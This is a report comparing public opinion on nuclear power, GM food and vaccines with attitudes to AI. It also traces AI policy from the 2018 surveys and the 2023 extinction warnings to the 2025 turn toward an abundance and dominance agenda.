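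These figures suggest that each accident turned more people against nuclear power, but the last two polls were seven years apart, so they don't show how opinion changed in between. The sociologist Eugene Rosa, who studied decades of polling, has given two different accounts. In his essay *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power*, he wrote that the public was ambivalent after Three Mile Island and became firmly opposed because of Chernobyl. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Pragmatic concerns fuel nuclear support*, however, his analysis showed that opposition grew strongly in the early 1980s, along with the build-up of nuclear weapons in Europe, and that Chernobyl had little effect. If the second account is right, fear of nuclear weapons caused much of the opposition that the first attributes to Chernobyl.

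Public opinion was only one of the US nuclear industry's problems. The industry already had serious trouble with costs and competition before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Hultman and Koomey (2013), in *Three Mile Island*, found that 40% of US reactor project cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident.

Support later recovered, though not steadily. Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S* puts support for using nuclear energy at 57% in 1994 and 62% in 2010. The Fukushima accident followed in March 2011, and by 2016 a majority of Americans were opposed. Gallup links that low point to cheap gas, which made nuclear power seem less necessary. By 2025 support had returned to 61%. Pew Research Center's *Support for expanding nuclear power is up in both parties* (2025) shows a similar rise, from 43% in 2020 to 59% in 2025. Support grew by 16 points among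 Republicans and 15 among Democrats.

People's own explanations suggest that they changed their minds about the benefits more than about the danger. Among supporters, 40% said their main reason was that nuclear power is clean or low-carbon, and only 13% said that it is safe. Safety was still the most common reason for opposing it. Gallup suggests that high inflation after 2021 also helped make people more receptive to nuclear power. The environmental argument has not always persuaded most people, since in a March 1999 poll cited by Rosa, 55% of Americans said they would not favour nuclear power as a way to deal with the pollution that causes climate change.

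Many Americans still don't want to live near a nuclear plant, even though fear of nuclear power has eased from its peak. Gallup's *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (2026) found in March that a record 46% wanted the country to put more emphasis on nuclear power, but 53% opposed a plant in their area.

### Modified crops

GM crops reached American and European markets in the mid-1990s, where governments regulated them very differently. The US Food and Drug Administration had decided in 1992 to judge a new food by what it contains rather than how breeders made it, so most GM foods needed no special approval from the agency. The European Union requires approval before anyone grows or sells a GM crop. It approved no new ones between 1998 and 2004, and then required labels on food in which more than 0.9% of an ingredient is GM. Since 2015 member states have been able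 to ban the growing of even approved crops, and France and Germany are among those that do.

Distrust of GM food was common in the United States as well as in Europe. In 2014, 57% of Americans told Pew that it was unsafe, even though their country is among the world's largest producers. Pew Research Center's *Many publics around world doubt safety of genetically modified foods* (2020) covers 20 places, in which a median of 48% called GM food unsafe and 13% safe, while 37% said they did not know enough to judge. Australia was the only place where as many people thought it safe as unsafe. Places with opposite laws on GM food therefore had similar public doubts about it. One likely reason is that most people gave the issue little thought.

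American campaigners concentrated on labels, which the industry feared would look like warnings. Vermont became the only state to put compulsory labelling into effect, in July 2016, before a federal law replaced its rules. Kolodinsky and Lusk (2018), in *Mandatory labels can improve attitudes toward genetically engineered food*, used this to test the fear. They combined surveys of Vermont residents with national surveys, more than 7,800 people in all between 2014 and 2017, and used a method called difference-in-differences:

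1. Measure how far opposition changed in Vermont after the labels appeared.
2. Measure how far it changed over the same period in the rest of the country, where there was no such law.
3. Subtract the second change from the first. The remainder is the estimated effect of the labels, provided that opinion in Vermont would otherwise have followed the national trend.

*Labeling decreases opposition toward GMOs, study finds* (Alliance for Science, 2018) reports an estimated 19% fall in opposition due to labeling. That figure combines a fall in Vermont with a rise nationally, so opposition within Vermont fell by less than 19%. Jayson Lusk had worried that labels would put people off GMOs, but concluded that this concern was "likely misplaced".

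The result makes sense if people fear a hazard less when they can choose to avoid it. But it comes from one small state, and the two sets of surveys asked different questions. According to Purdue University's *Ag economists*, Vermonters rated how strongly they opposed GM food, while the national sample rated how concerned they were. A national disclosure rule has applied since 2022, but opinion has not visibly improved. *As Harvest Season Meets Holiday Tables* (Phillips, 2025) reports that 37% of Americans in a 2025 International Food Information Council survey viewed biotechnology in food unfavourably and 20% favourably. The unfavourable share had grown since 2016, and only about one in ten looked for the "bioengineered" label when shopping. The evidence suggests that labels do not frighten people, but it remains uncertain whether labels reassure them.

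### Vaccines

Public trust in childhood vaccines started much higher, and for a long time it differed little by party. In 2009, 71% of Republicans and 71% of Democrats told Pew that vaccination should be compulsory. A modest gap had opened by 2014, with 65% of Republicans and 76% of Democrats in favour. The gap widened much more during the COVID-19 pandemic. In 2019, 79% of Republicans and 86% of Democrats said that healthy children should have to be vaccinated to attend public school. By 2023, Republican support had dropped to 57%, while Democratic support was almost unchanged at 85%.

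Yet 88% of Americans in 2023 said that the benefits of the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine outweigh its risks, the same share as in 2019. In 2024, only 51% told Gallup that the government should require all parents to have their children vaccinated. So the disagreement was more about compulsion than about safety. Many Republicans had objected to COVID-19 vaccine mandates, and the timing suggests that some of them extended the objection to older vaccines. In CIDRAP's *Poll reveals plunging trust in CDC guidance*, the survey researcher Gillian SteelFisher says that most people support childhood vaccines and think them safe, but that many families are asking what requirements mean for their authority as parents.

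Distrust of official vaccine advice no longer always means opposition to vaccines. In a June poll with Ipsos, Axios (2025) found that 54% of Americans did not trust the federal government's COVID-19 vaccine recommendations. By then the government had stopped recommending the vaccine for healthy pregnant women, so some of the distrust probably came from people who thought officials were too sceptical of vaccines.

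### The deficit model

Many scientists attribute gaps like these to the public's lack of knowledge. Critics call this explanation the deficit model because it treats distrust of a technology as a knowledge deficit that information can fill. In Pew's survey, 84% of AAAS members called the public's limited knowledge of science a major problem, and three-quarters said too little science teaching in schools was a major cause.

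The public certainly lacks some knowledge. When Purdue University (2026) surveyed retired and non-retired Americans in February, 24% of one group and 31% of the other agreed that food containing deoxyribonucleic acid is unsafe to eat. Deoxyribonucleic acid is DNA, which is in nearly everything people eat. Trust in GM food also rises with education, but a degree closes only part of the gap. In 2014, 49% of American college graduates considered GM food safe, 39 points below the AAAS members.

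The most striking evidence for the deficit model is a study by Fernbach, Light and colleagues (2019), *Extreme opponents of genetically modified foods know the least*. They asked 501 American adults how strongly they opposed GM food and how concerned they were about it, and averaged the answers into a score from 1 to 7. Participants then rated their own understanding of GM food and judged whether 15 scientific statements were true or false, including one about whether electrons are smaller than atoms. Depending on the participant's confidence, a correct answer earned up to 3 points and a wrong one lost up to 3, so total scores could range from −45 to +45.

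Each extra point of opposition was associated with a test score 1.35 points lower and a self-rating of understanding 0.26 points higher on a seven-point scale. At those average rates, the most extreme opponents scored about 8 points lower than people with no opposition but rated their own understanding about 1.6 points higher. This makes educators' work harder, because people who think they already understand a subject have little reason to listen.

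Two other results limit how much the study can explain. In European survey data from 2005 that Fernbach and colleagues reanalysed, the correlation between opposition and knowledge was −0.16 in France and −0.18 in Germany, which corresponds to only about 3% of the variation in opposition. And when the researchers asked another 499 Americans similar questions about climate change, knowledge had no significant relation to opinion, while conservatives and liberals were far apart. As cultural cognition predicts, knowing more science may not bring people closer to scientists' views once a subject has become tied to party identity.

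The study also cannot show that ignorance causes opposition, or that teaching people would reduce it. The food council's surveys give some reason to doubt that it would. Between 2016 and 2025, the share of Americans who said they lacked the information to form an opinion on food biotechnology fell from 25% to 15%, yet unfavourable views grew. Information about benefits may not help much either. The study summarised in Genetic Literacy Project's *Do consumers accept gene-edited foods?* (2023) found that telling American consumers about health and environmental benefits did not soften their resistance to gene-edited food. This finding is less encouraging for the abundance narrative than the nuclear experiments on the affect heuristic, in which praising benefits also lowered perceived risk.

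### Telling people that scientists agree

In a more modest version of the deficit model, people need to learn only what geneticists think, not genetics itself. Many are mistaken about what geneticists think. In 2014, 67% of Americans said that scientists do not clearly understand the health effects of GM crops. Genetic Literacy Project's *Majority of Americans still unaware of scientific consensus* (2016) describes a later survey in which most were unaware that scientists agree the crops are safe. In theory, a message such as "nine out of ten scientists say this is safe" first corrects people's estimate of how far scientists agree, and the corrected estimate then changes their own beliefs.

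Telling people that scientists agree changes their estimate of that agreement much more than it changes their own beliefs. Van Stekelenburg and colleagues (2022) combined 43 experiments on climate change, GM food and vaccination. A single message about the scientific consensus raised people's estimate of scientific agreement by 0.55 standard deviations, but raised their own belief in the facts by only 0.12. The results for climate change and GM food were very similar, and there were too few experiments on vaccines to judge them separately.

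A small effect can still matter if it lasts and changes behavior. In the Czech Republic, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) surveyed 9,650 doctors and found that 90% trusted the COVID-19 vaccines, far more than most of the public assumed. They showed this figure to a randomly chosen group within a sample of about 2,100 people and followed the whole sample for nine months. Vaccination was about 4 percentage points higher among those who had seen the figure. The message was true and easy to check, and it came from a profession that people meet in person and generally trust.

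### Distrust as a judgement about institutions

Sociologists raised a deeper objection to the deficit model, arguing that people may be judging the institution that speaks to them, and may have good reasons for doing so. The classic case is Brian Wynne's study of sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England. After Chernobyl's fallout reached the hills in 1986, government scientists restricted sheep sales and told farmers that the contamination would pass within about three weeks. They had relied on research into clay soils, which bind radioactive caesium so that plants absorb little of it. In the peaty soils of the uplands, grass could still take it up, and some restrictions lasted for decades. Although the farmers knew less physics than the scientists, they knew more about their own land and had seen confident official advice prove wrong.

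European shoppers had a comparable experience just before GM food arrived. For years British ministers insisted that beef was safe despite "mad cow disease", but in March 1996 they announced that the disease was probably linked to a fatal brain disease in people. On nuclear power, Rosa blames past accidents, a wider mistrust of institutions, and an industry that misrepresented its safety, costs and waste problem. Public distrust can also be useful. *Nuclear reactions*, an article written after Three Mile Island, describes it as a counterweight to the industry's pressure for looser rules.

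This objection explains why more facts from the same source often fail to persuade, but it does not make the distrustful right about the technology. A company that misled the public about one product may still sell another that is harmless. In a follow-up by Fernbach and colleagues, 73% of those with some concern or opposition gave food safety or health as their main reason, and this is the question on which scientists agree. Distrust is a reason to check a claim with somebody independent. Independent bodies such as the US National Academies had checked GM food, but most people had not heard the result.

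### What carries over to AI

The nuclear record suggests that the public can come back to a technology it has turned against, but that this may take decades and may depend as much on energy prices as on anything the industry says. It also suggests that opposition to a nearby site is separate from opinion of the technology, which already looks true of AI. Gallup's *Energy* reports that seven in ten Americans oppose an AI data centre in their area, compared with 53% who oppose a local nuclear plant. The vaccine record shows how quickly a party can change its mind about government requirements while most people's view of vaccines stays the same. Supporters of AI rules could lose one party in the same way, even if fear of AI stayed high in both parties.

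Consensus messages are much harder to transfer to AI, because surveys of AI experts show wide disagreement about catastrophe. A campaigner can report that 88% of AAAS members consider GM food safe, but there is no similar agreement that advanced AI will be safe or that it will be disastrous. An honest campaigner would have to say that experts are divided, which could alarm some people and lead others to dismiss the subject.

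Many AI experts also work for the companies whose products they are judging. People who remember the nuclear industry's promises have reason to discount these experts' reassurances. Their warnings are harder to assess, because an engineer who says an employer's product may be dangerous seems to be speaking against self-interest, yet critics such as Merchant suspect a commercial motive. Fewer outsiders also have the technical knowledge to settle the matter.

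The public also has more direct experience of AI than of these earlier technologies. Hardly anyone operates a reactor, people who eat GM food rarely notice it, and a vaccine's benefit is an illness that never comes. AI users can see for themselves when it helps and when it gets things wrong. In Purdue University's *Consumers mostly support AI tools to improve food and agriculture* (2025), many consumers reported using AI weekly or even daily, and they generally supported its use in producing food. Daily use should make people better judges of whether AI saves time or gives bad advice. But they learn very little from it about the risk of losing control of AI, just as people can't learn how likely a reactor is to melt down by using its electricity.

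## From early surveys to the warnings of 2023

Before OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, people often didn't know when they were using AI, so they could learn little about it from experience. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, showed Americans a list of ten products that rely on AI. Most recognised that virtual assistants and driverless cars use it, but not that Google Search, Google Translate and Netflix recommendations do.

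Other pollsters had already asked Americans about AI, but Zhang and Dafoe aimed for breadth, with questions on automation, regulation, trust and the long-term future. The polling firm YouGov ran their survey online in June 2018 with 2,000 adults, selected from its own panel to match a random sample of the population. This method is more careful than an ordinary opt-in poll, but it does not produce a probability sample.

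### Mild support in 2018

Each respondent read a short definition of AI and five examples of its use, drawn at random from a list that included translation and disease diagnosis. 41% said they supported developing AI, 22% opposed it, 28% were neutral, and 10% did not know. Examples like disease diagnosis may have made the answers slightly more favorable. Support was 57% among college graduates and 29% among people with no more than a high-school education. It was 59% in households earning over $100,000 and 33% in those earning under $30,000. Zhang and Dafoe suggest that people whose jobs are easier to automate had less reason to be enthusiastic.

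In a YouGov survey, 82% of respondents agreed that AI and robots "require careful management" and 6% disagreed. Few people would oppose careful management, so the result is weaker evidence of demand for regulation than it seems.

People were more doubtful about "high-level machine intelligence", which the survey defined as machines that do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the typical human. Only 31% supported developing it, and 27% opposed it. About a quarter expected it to be good for humanity in the long run. Another 34% expected harm, including 12% who chose "extremely bad", an answer that mentioned possible human extinction. The median respondent gave it a 54% chance of arriving by 2028.

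Center for the Governance of AI's *High-level machine intelligence* compares these answers with a 2016 survey of AI researchers, who gave a 50% chance of such machines by 2061, under a stricter definition. On average, the researchers put the chance of an extremely good outcome at 27% and of an extremely bad one at 9%. The 9% is not directly comparable with the public's 12%, because researchers spread probabilities over all the outcomes while members of the public picked one. On a common scale from −2 to +2, the researchers averaged 0.08 and the public −0.17. Experts were therefore more optimistic than the public even before ChatGPT, though both groups were close to neutral.

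These fears were not very salient. The same respondents placed AI among the less likely and less damaging of 15 global risks for the next ten years, well below cyber attacks and natural disasters. They may have thought AI was not very dangerous, or expected the danger to come later. Among 13 problems specific to AI, they gave most weight to surveillance, fake content, cyber attacks and data privacy. They considered an AI failure that killed a tenth of humanity less likely than these problems.

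The companion paper, *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2019), also reports a result that fits poorly with the theory that trust shapes perceived risk. Trust in the organisations developing AI did not predict support for developing it, unlike in earlier research on GM food. Respondents trusted technology companies more than the federal government to manage AI (41% against 26%), although they distrusted Facebook in particular.

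The survey also included an early framing experiment about an arms race between the United States and China. A message warning that such a race could lead to a catastrophic war slightly reduced support for more spending on military AI. Neither a patriotic message nor one quoting the physicist Stephen Hawking on AI's threat to humanity had a detectable effect.

Later surveys found similarly mild opinions. *Support for AI Development* (2024) describes a weekly survey, run from 2020 to 2022, in which Americans rated their support from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support). The average stayed at or above the midpoint of 4 in all 82 weeks. In *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic*, Kelley, Moessner and colleagues (2020) surveyed 10,005 people in eight countries and found the four themes named in the title. Most of these researchers worked for Google, which had an interest in the answers.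 Pew's separate series on concern and excitement began in 2021 with gloomier results.

### From the pause letter to Bletchley Park

ChatGPT gained users very quickly. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January 2023. On 14 March OpenAI released a more capable model, GPT-4, and eight days later the Future of Life Institute published an open letter.

The Future of Life Institute's letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and to use the time to agree on safety rules that outside experts would audit. It called for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. Its other proposals included new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, legal liability for harm and public funding for safety research. It combined the risk narratives of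 propaganda, job losses and loss of control, and promised a "flourishing future" if society took its time.

Fortune (2023) reported that more than 1,100 people had signed the letter by 29 March, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The total later passed 31,000. The letter drew attention but did not lead to a pause. O'Brien of the Associated Press reported that the leaders of OpenAI, Microsoft and Google did not sign it and rejected a pause.

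In early May Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies much of modern AI, left Google to speak freely about its dangers. On 16 May a US Senate subcommittee questioned Sam Altman of OpenAI, Christina Montgomery of IBM and the psychologist Gary Marcus. The Senate Judiciary Committee's official record, *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), shows that the Democratic chairman, Richard Blumenthal, opened by playing an AI imitation of his voice reading remarks that ChatGPT had written. He mentioned cancer cures, then fraud, disinformation and housing discrimination, and called the loss of millions of jobs perhaps "the biggest nightmare". Josh Hawley, the senior Republican, asked whether AI would turn out like the printing press or the atom bomb. He said the hearing could not have taken place a year earlier, because the technology had not yet "burst into public consciousness".

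Altman asked for regulation focused on the few companies able to train the largest models, including OpenAI, according to GeekWire's *OpenAI's Sam Altman calls for 'incredible scrutiny' of major AI tech companies* (2023). IBM wanted a narrower approach that it called "precision regulation", and Fortune noted that industry leaders generally welcomed some oversight but warned against heavy-handed rules. The law firm Pillsbury listed Richard Durbin and Lindsey Graham among the senators of both parties who supported a federal agency for AI.

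Two weeks later, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, announced a much shorter warning in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The warning was a single sentence, which stated that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. This time the company leaders signed, including Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another founder of the field, also signed. Roose (2023) counted more than 350 signatories in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*. IT Brew's *AI CEOs sign statement warning they're ushering in risk of extinction* (2023) noted that Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta and had shared computing's highest award with Hinton and Bengio, had not signed.

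Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, told O'Brien that he kept the statement short so that scientists who disagreed about the most likely dangers and the best remedies could all sign it. That made it a good way to show the press and governments that the worry was respectable, but it gave governments no guidance on what to do.

In July seven companies made voluntary safety commitments at the White House. Blumenthal welcomed them but called them "unspecific and unenforceable" at a second hearing on 25 July, where Amodei, Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell testified. Extinction was discussed more this time. *Partial Transcript of Recent Senate Hearing Discussing AI X-Risk*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, expresses surprise at how much of the hearing was about it. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, Amodei stressed a more immediate danger, that AI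 could help many more people misuse biology. He added that he would not have founded Anthropic unless he believed the benefits could outweigh the risks.

The senators added concerns of their own to the scientists' warnings. Blumenthal concluded that the country needed a regulator, partly to research defences against AI that escapes control, but he still named job loss as one of the worst dangers. Hawley's "true nightmare" was AI in the hands of one, two or three corporations that behave like governments. The two men had already introduced a bill to deny AI companies the legal immunity that protects social media platforms.

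On 30 October President Biden signed an executive order that set safety standards for AI and also dealt with privacy, fraud, bias and workers. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports that federal AI bills rose from 88 in 2022 to 181 in 2023, but that Congress passed no comprehensive law. States introduced 191 bills in 2023 and enacted 14.

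The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, took the warnings to other governments. On 1 and 2 November he hosted ministers, company leaders and researchers at Bletchley Park. In the Bletchley Declaration, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged that the most advanced AI could cause "catastrophic" harm, whether deliberate or unintentional. Leading companies agreed to let governments test new models before release, but the agreement was not binding. Britain and the United States each announced an institute to do this testing, and Bengio took charge of an international scientific report on AI safety. Seven months after the pause letter, governments had accepted much of its diagnosis and some of its milder remedies, but they had not adopted the pause it called for.

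### Did local officials change their minds?

Speeches show what politicians say when AI is in the news, but Hatz and colleagues have better evidence of what a wider group of officials thought. The non-profit CivicPulse drew random samples of elected officials from American counties, towns and townships with more than 1,000 residents. It asked the same questions of 524 officials in spring 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and 504 in May and June 2023, around the time of the first Senate hearing and the extinction statement.

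| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Government should regulate AI (all officials) | 56% | 74% |
| Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| Republicans | 43% | 68% |
| AI's effect on the US until 2100 will be positive | 37% | 22% |
| AI's effect on the US until 2100 will be negative | 35% | 55% |

The 18-point rise in support for regulation has a margin of error of about 6 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Support appears to have risen more among Republicans than among Democrats, but the study's own test could not rule out that this difference was due to chance.

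In the two survey years combined, 83% of officials expected AI to bring more surveillance between 2025 and 2050, 69% expected more misinformation and 62% expected more innovation, while 48% expected fewer local jobs and 17% expected more. The main analysis found no statistically significant change in any of these expectations, and Hatz and colleagues conclude that they do not appear to have shifted.

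That conclusion is probably too strong. The analysis counted "don't know" as a neutral answer. When the researchers instead estimated what those officials would have said, the 2023 group was significantly more pessimistic about jobs, quality of life, the economy, democracy and misinformation. Each official also saw only some of these questions, which makes a real change harder to detect. None of the questions was about losing control of AI or about extinction, the subjects of the 2023 warnings, so officials who had come to worry about those could express it only in the question about 2100.

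The two surveys reached different people, so they cannot show that any individual changed their mind. The officials who chose to reply in 2023 may have differed from those who replied in 2022. The 2023 sample had slightly more Republicans (59% against 55%), who were less keen on regulation, and that difference alone would have made any rise in support for regulation look smaller. Two points in time are also too few to separate the effect of the letters from the effect of ChatGPT itself. Local officials don't write federal law, and more than half said they felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI.

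Funders concerned about catastrophic risk helped pay for much of this research. The Long-Term Future Fund financed the survey of officials, and Good Ventures, a foundation that also supports work on AI safety, helped finance Zhang and Dafoe's survey. Both teams preregistered their analyses and published detailed results, which limits how much a sponsor's interests could shape the findings.

### Marketing and distraction

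Critics suspected that company leaders stood to gain from the alarm. The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of 'risk of extinction' from new technology* (2023) quotes Brian Merchant, then the paper's technology columnist, who had written in March that for someone in Altman's position "apocalyptic doomsaying" about AI's power "serves your marketing strategy". The technology writer Alex Kantrowitz complained that the Center for AI Safety's funding was opaque and wondered whether the campaign was connected to the executives' calls for regulation. Facebook had earlier asked for regulation and so gained a say when the laws were written.

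The executives' behaviour gives this suspicion some support. They rejected the pause, which would have cost them money, and signed a one-sentence statement that required nothing of them. But a commercial motive does not explain why Hinton gave up his job at Google, why university professors such as Russell signed, or why Meta's leaders did not sign even though the company was also promoting itself as a power in AI.

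Others objected that talk of extinction drew attention away from harms that AI was already causing. Meredith Whittaker called it a "ghost story" in June 2023. Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, argued that ranking hypothetical dangers above existing ones diverts money and lawmakers' time. Hendrycks replied that society can manage the "urgent, ongoing harms" while starting to address possible catastrophes.

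Buolamwini's claim is causal, and researchers later tested a version of it in experiments. Governments' actions in 2023 partly support each side. Three of the four Bletchley discussions of risk dealt with catastrophe or loss of control, and only one with democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers said other forums were handling those subjects. Speaking in London on the summit's first day, Vice-President Kamala Harris objected that when an old man loses his health care because of a faulty algorithm, that is "existential" for him. But Biden's order, signed two days earlier, covered many present harms, and Buolamwini herself called it comprehensive.

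The local officials' support for two policies aimed at present harms, stricter privacy rules and checking hiring software for bias, also showed no significant change between 2022 and 2023. But each official answered only five of the fifteen policy questions, so the surveys could easily have missed a moderate fall in support.

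## Why policymakers and investors turned to the abundance story, late 2023 to 2025

At the end of 2023, people who warned about AI still had governments' attention. *The Sam Altman drama points to a deeper split*, a press article from that November, described regulators as so far "receptive to the doomers' argument" (a mocking name for people who fear an AI catastrophe). Fifteen months later, the American vice-president told a summit of world leaders that he had not come to talk about safety.

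### The failed removal of Sam Altman

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit and restructured in 2019 to raise capital. The non-profit's board stayed in charge, and most of its members were independent directors who held no shares. Altman presented this as a safeguard. *Sam Altman’s Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse* quotes him as saying in June 2023, "The board can fire me, I think that's important."

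On 17 November the board fired Altman. In the statement published by OpenAI (2023), the directors accused him of not being "consistently candid" with them but did not mention any danger from AI. Many people still took the dispute for a fight over how fast to build AI. According to Fortune (2023), Andreessen, whose manifesto had appeared a month earlier, posted "E/acc!" that weekend. The term is short for effective accelerationism, the view that technology should advance as fast as possible.

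More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, its largest investor, and Altman returned within five days of being fired. Two directors with links to effective altruism left the board, and a former Treasury secretary and a former software executive joined it. The philosopher Toby Ord, who has long warned of human extinction, said of the directors that "they couldn't fire him, and that was bad". A New York Times column, reposted by Portside as *A.I. Belongs to the Capitalists Now*, concluded that one vision of AI had "clearly won out".

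The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated for the company, gave a different account. According to OpenAI, it found that trust between Altman and the board had broken down, and that the board's decision to remove him did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Axios' *AI's destiny* (2024) notes that OpenAI released only a brief summary of the report. If the summary is right, the board and Altman were not fighting over safety, so the outcome was not a defeat for safety concerns. The episode shows more clearly that investors and employees could overrule a board that owned no stake in the company.

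Investors continued to fund AI companies, putting $6.6 billion into OpenAI in October 2024 at a valuation of $157 billion. By March 2025, a new funding round valued the company at $300 billion. These figures reflect expected profit, and investors can expect a company to be very profitable while fearing its products.

### California's SB 1047

California's Senate Bill 1047, written by state senator Scott Wiener, would have turned some of the warnings of 2023 into binding law. It applied to the models that took the most money and computing power to train, and would have required their developers to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm. Gluck (2024), in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*, gives cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction as examples, and says the bill would also have imposed a form of liability on developers. The State Assembly passed it 41 to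 9, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*.

OpenAI and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill. The chamber's president, Jennifer Barrera, said in a statement that the bill would have "stifled AI innovation", though she called efforts to promote AI safety "critical". Among scientists, Hinton and Bengio supported the bill, while LeCun and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University opposed it.

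Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he argued that a model's size is a poor guide to its danger. He said a small, specialised model could be as dangerous as a large one, and that the bill would have applied strict standards to trivial uses of a large model. He also noted that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. But he agreed with Senator Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he had signed more than a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" in the previous 30 days. Wiener replied in a release from his office that voluntary commitments are unenforceable and that the companies now faced "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers".

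Newsom's later conduct only partly fits the reasons he gave for the veto. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. It selects models by the computing power used to train them, the kind of test he had criticised, but omits the liability for catastrophic harm that companies had fought. This suggests that the cost to industry influenced his 2024 decision more than he admitted in his veto message.

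### Dominance as national policy

President Trump cancelled Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office (Counsel Stack). The next day he hosted Altman and other executives to announce Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres. On 23 January he signed *Executive Order 14179* (White House, 2025), which made "global AI dominance" the aim of national policy and told officials to find and undo any action under Biden's order that stood in the way. The new order uses the word "safe" only once, when it cites the title of Biden's order.

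Vice-President JD Vance took this policy to the AI summit in Paris on 11 February. According to the transcript, Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), he said he was there to discuss "AI opportunity", and that the future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". He promised that AI would never replace human beings, and criticised the European Union's rules on privacy and online content. He also said that when a dominant company asks for safety rules, officials should ask whether the rules serve the public or the company. That was a fair question, but the leading companies did not reliably support regulation. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 only months earlier.

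Vance acknowledged that not all safety concerns "go out the window". Deseret News (2025) reports that he refused to sign the summit's closing statement. Richards (2025), a policy director at the US Chamber of Commerce, welcomed the speech as "a much-needed paradigm shift" after the British and Korean summits on safety.

The administration published its fullest statement, the *AI Action Plan*, in July. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), expresses more concern about AI's risks than Vance's speech did. It acknowledges that engineers often cannot explain why a model produced a given answer, and proposes research on how to control AI. It calls for the government to test whether leading models could help with cyberattacks or with making chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It would require federally funded laboratories to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen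 their customers. The plan also proposes studying job losses and paying for retraining.

At the same time, they told the government's standards agency to delete misinformation and diversity from its guidance on AI risk. Washington still took national security dangers seriously and gave some attention to jobs, but it dropped several of the present harms that had concerned Biden's officials. Business approved, and the White House's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump’s Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025) collects praise from well outside the technology industry, including from the oil company Chevron and a lobby group for soft-drink makers.

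### Europe and Britain

The names of the summits changed with the mood, from Sunak's AI Safety Summit in 2023 to President Emmanuel Macron's AI Action Summit. According to the University of Arizona's *Vice President Vance Attends AI Action Summit* (2025), Macron wanted to promote an optimistic vision, with innovation and investment among the main themes. Dayton Daily News' *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit* (2025) adds that the organisers hoped to draw money to European AI. Macron promoted France's nuclear electricity to data-centre builders with the slogan "plug, baby, plug" and announced €109 billion of investment.

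At the same summit, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, announced a plan to raise €200 billion for AI across the EU. That week the Commission also dropped a proposed law on liability for harm done by AI. Adamson and Madhani (2025), reporting from Paris, still saw a widening "three-way rift" over AI's future. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to delay parts of the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, but the Act stayed in force. Europe moved towards the abundance narrative without adopting the American conclusion that regulation was the main threat.

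In Britain, the Labour Party won the 2024 election promising binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models. Six months later, Keir Starmer's new government adopted an *AI Opportunities Action Plan* centred on growth and data centres, and by the end of 2025 it had not introduced the promised bill. Britain, like the United States, refused to sign the Paris statement, partly because ministers thought it didn't address national security enough. Days later they renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. As in Washington, it remained respectable for officials to discuss AI's dangers when they could present them as security issues.

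### The fight over state laws

American states did not follow. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reports that state legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025. Hatz and colleagues report 191 for 2023, though the two counts may use different definitions.

Republicans in the House of Representatives tried to stop this with a ten-year ban on state AI regulation in Trump's budget bill. Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now* lists legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors among the opponents. Senator Ted Cruz, who led the effort, agreed with fellow Republican Marsha Blackburn to shorten the ban to five years and exempt some laws, but the deal collapsed. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

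The Republican dissenters feared fake videos, job losses and weaker states' rights, according to The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025). None of these objections depends on a belief in catastrophe. The ban's opponents had not given up on abundance either. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, the Democrat Maria Cantwell defends state laws that target robocalls and fakes, and also looks forward to a federal framework that "accelerates U.S. leadership".

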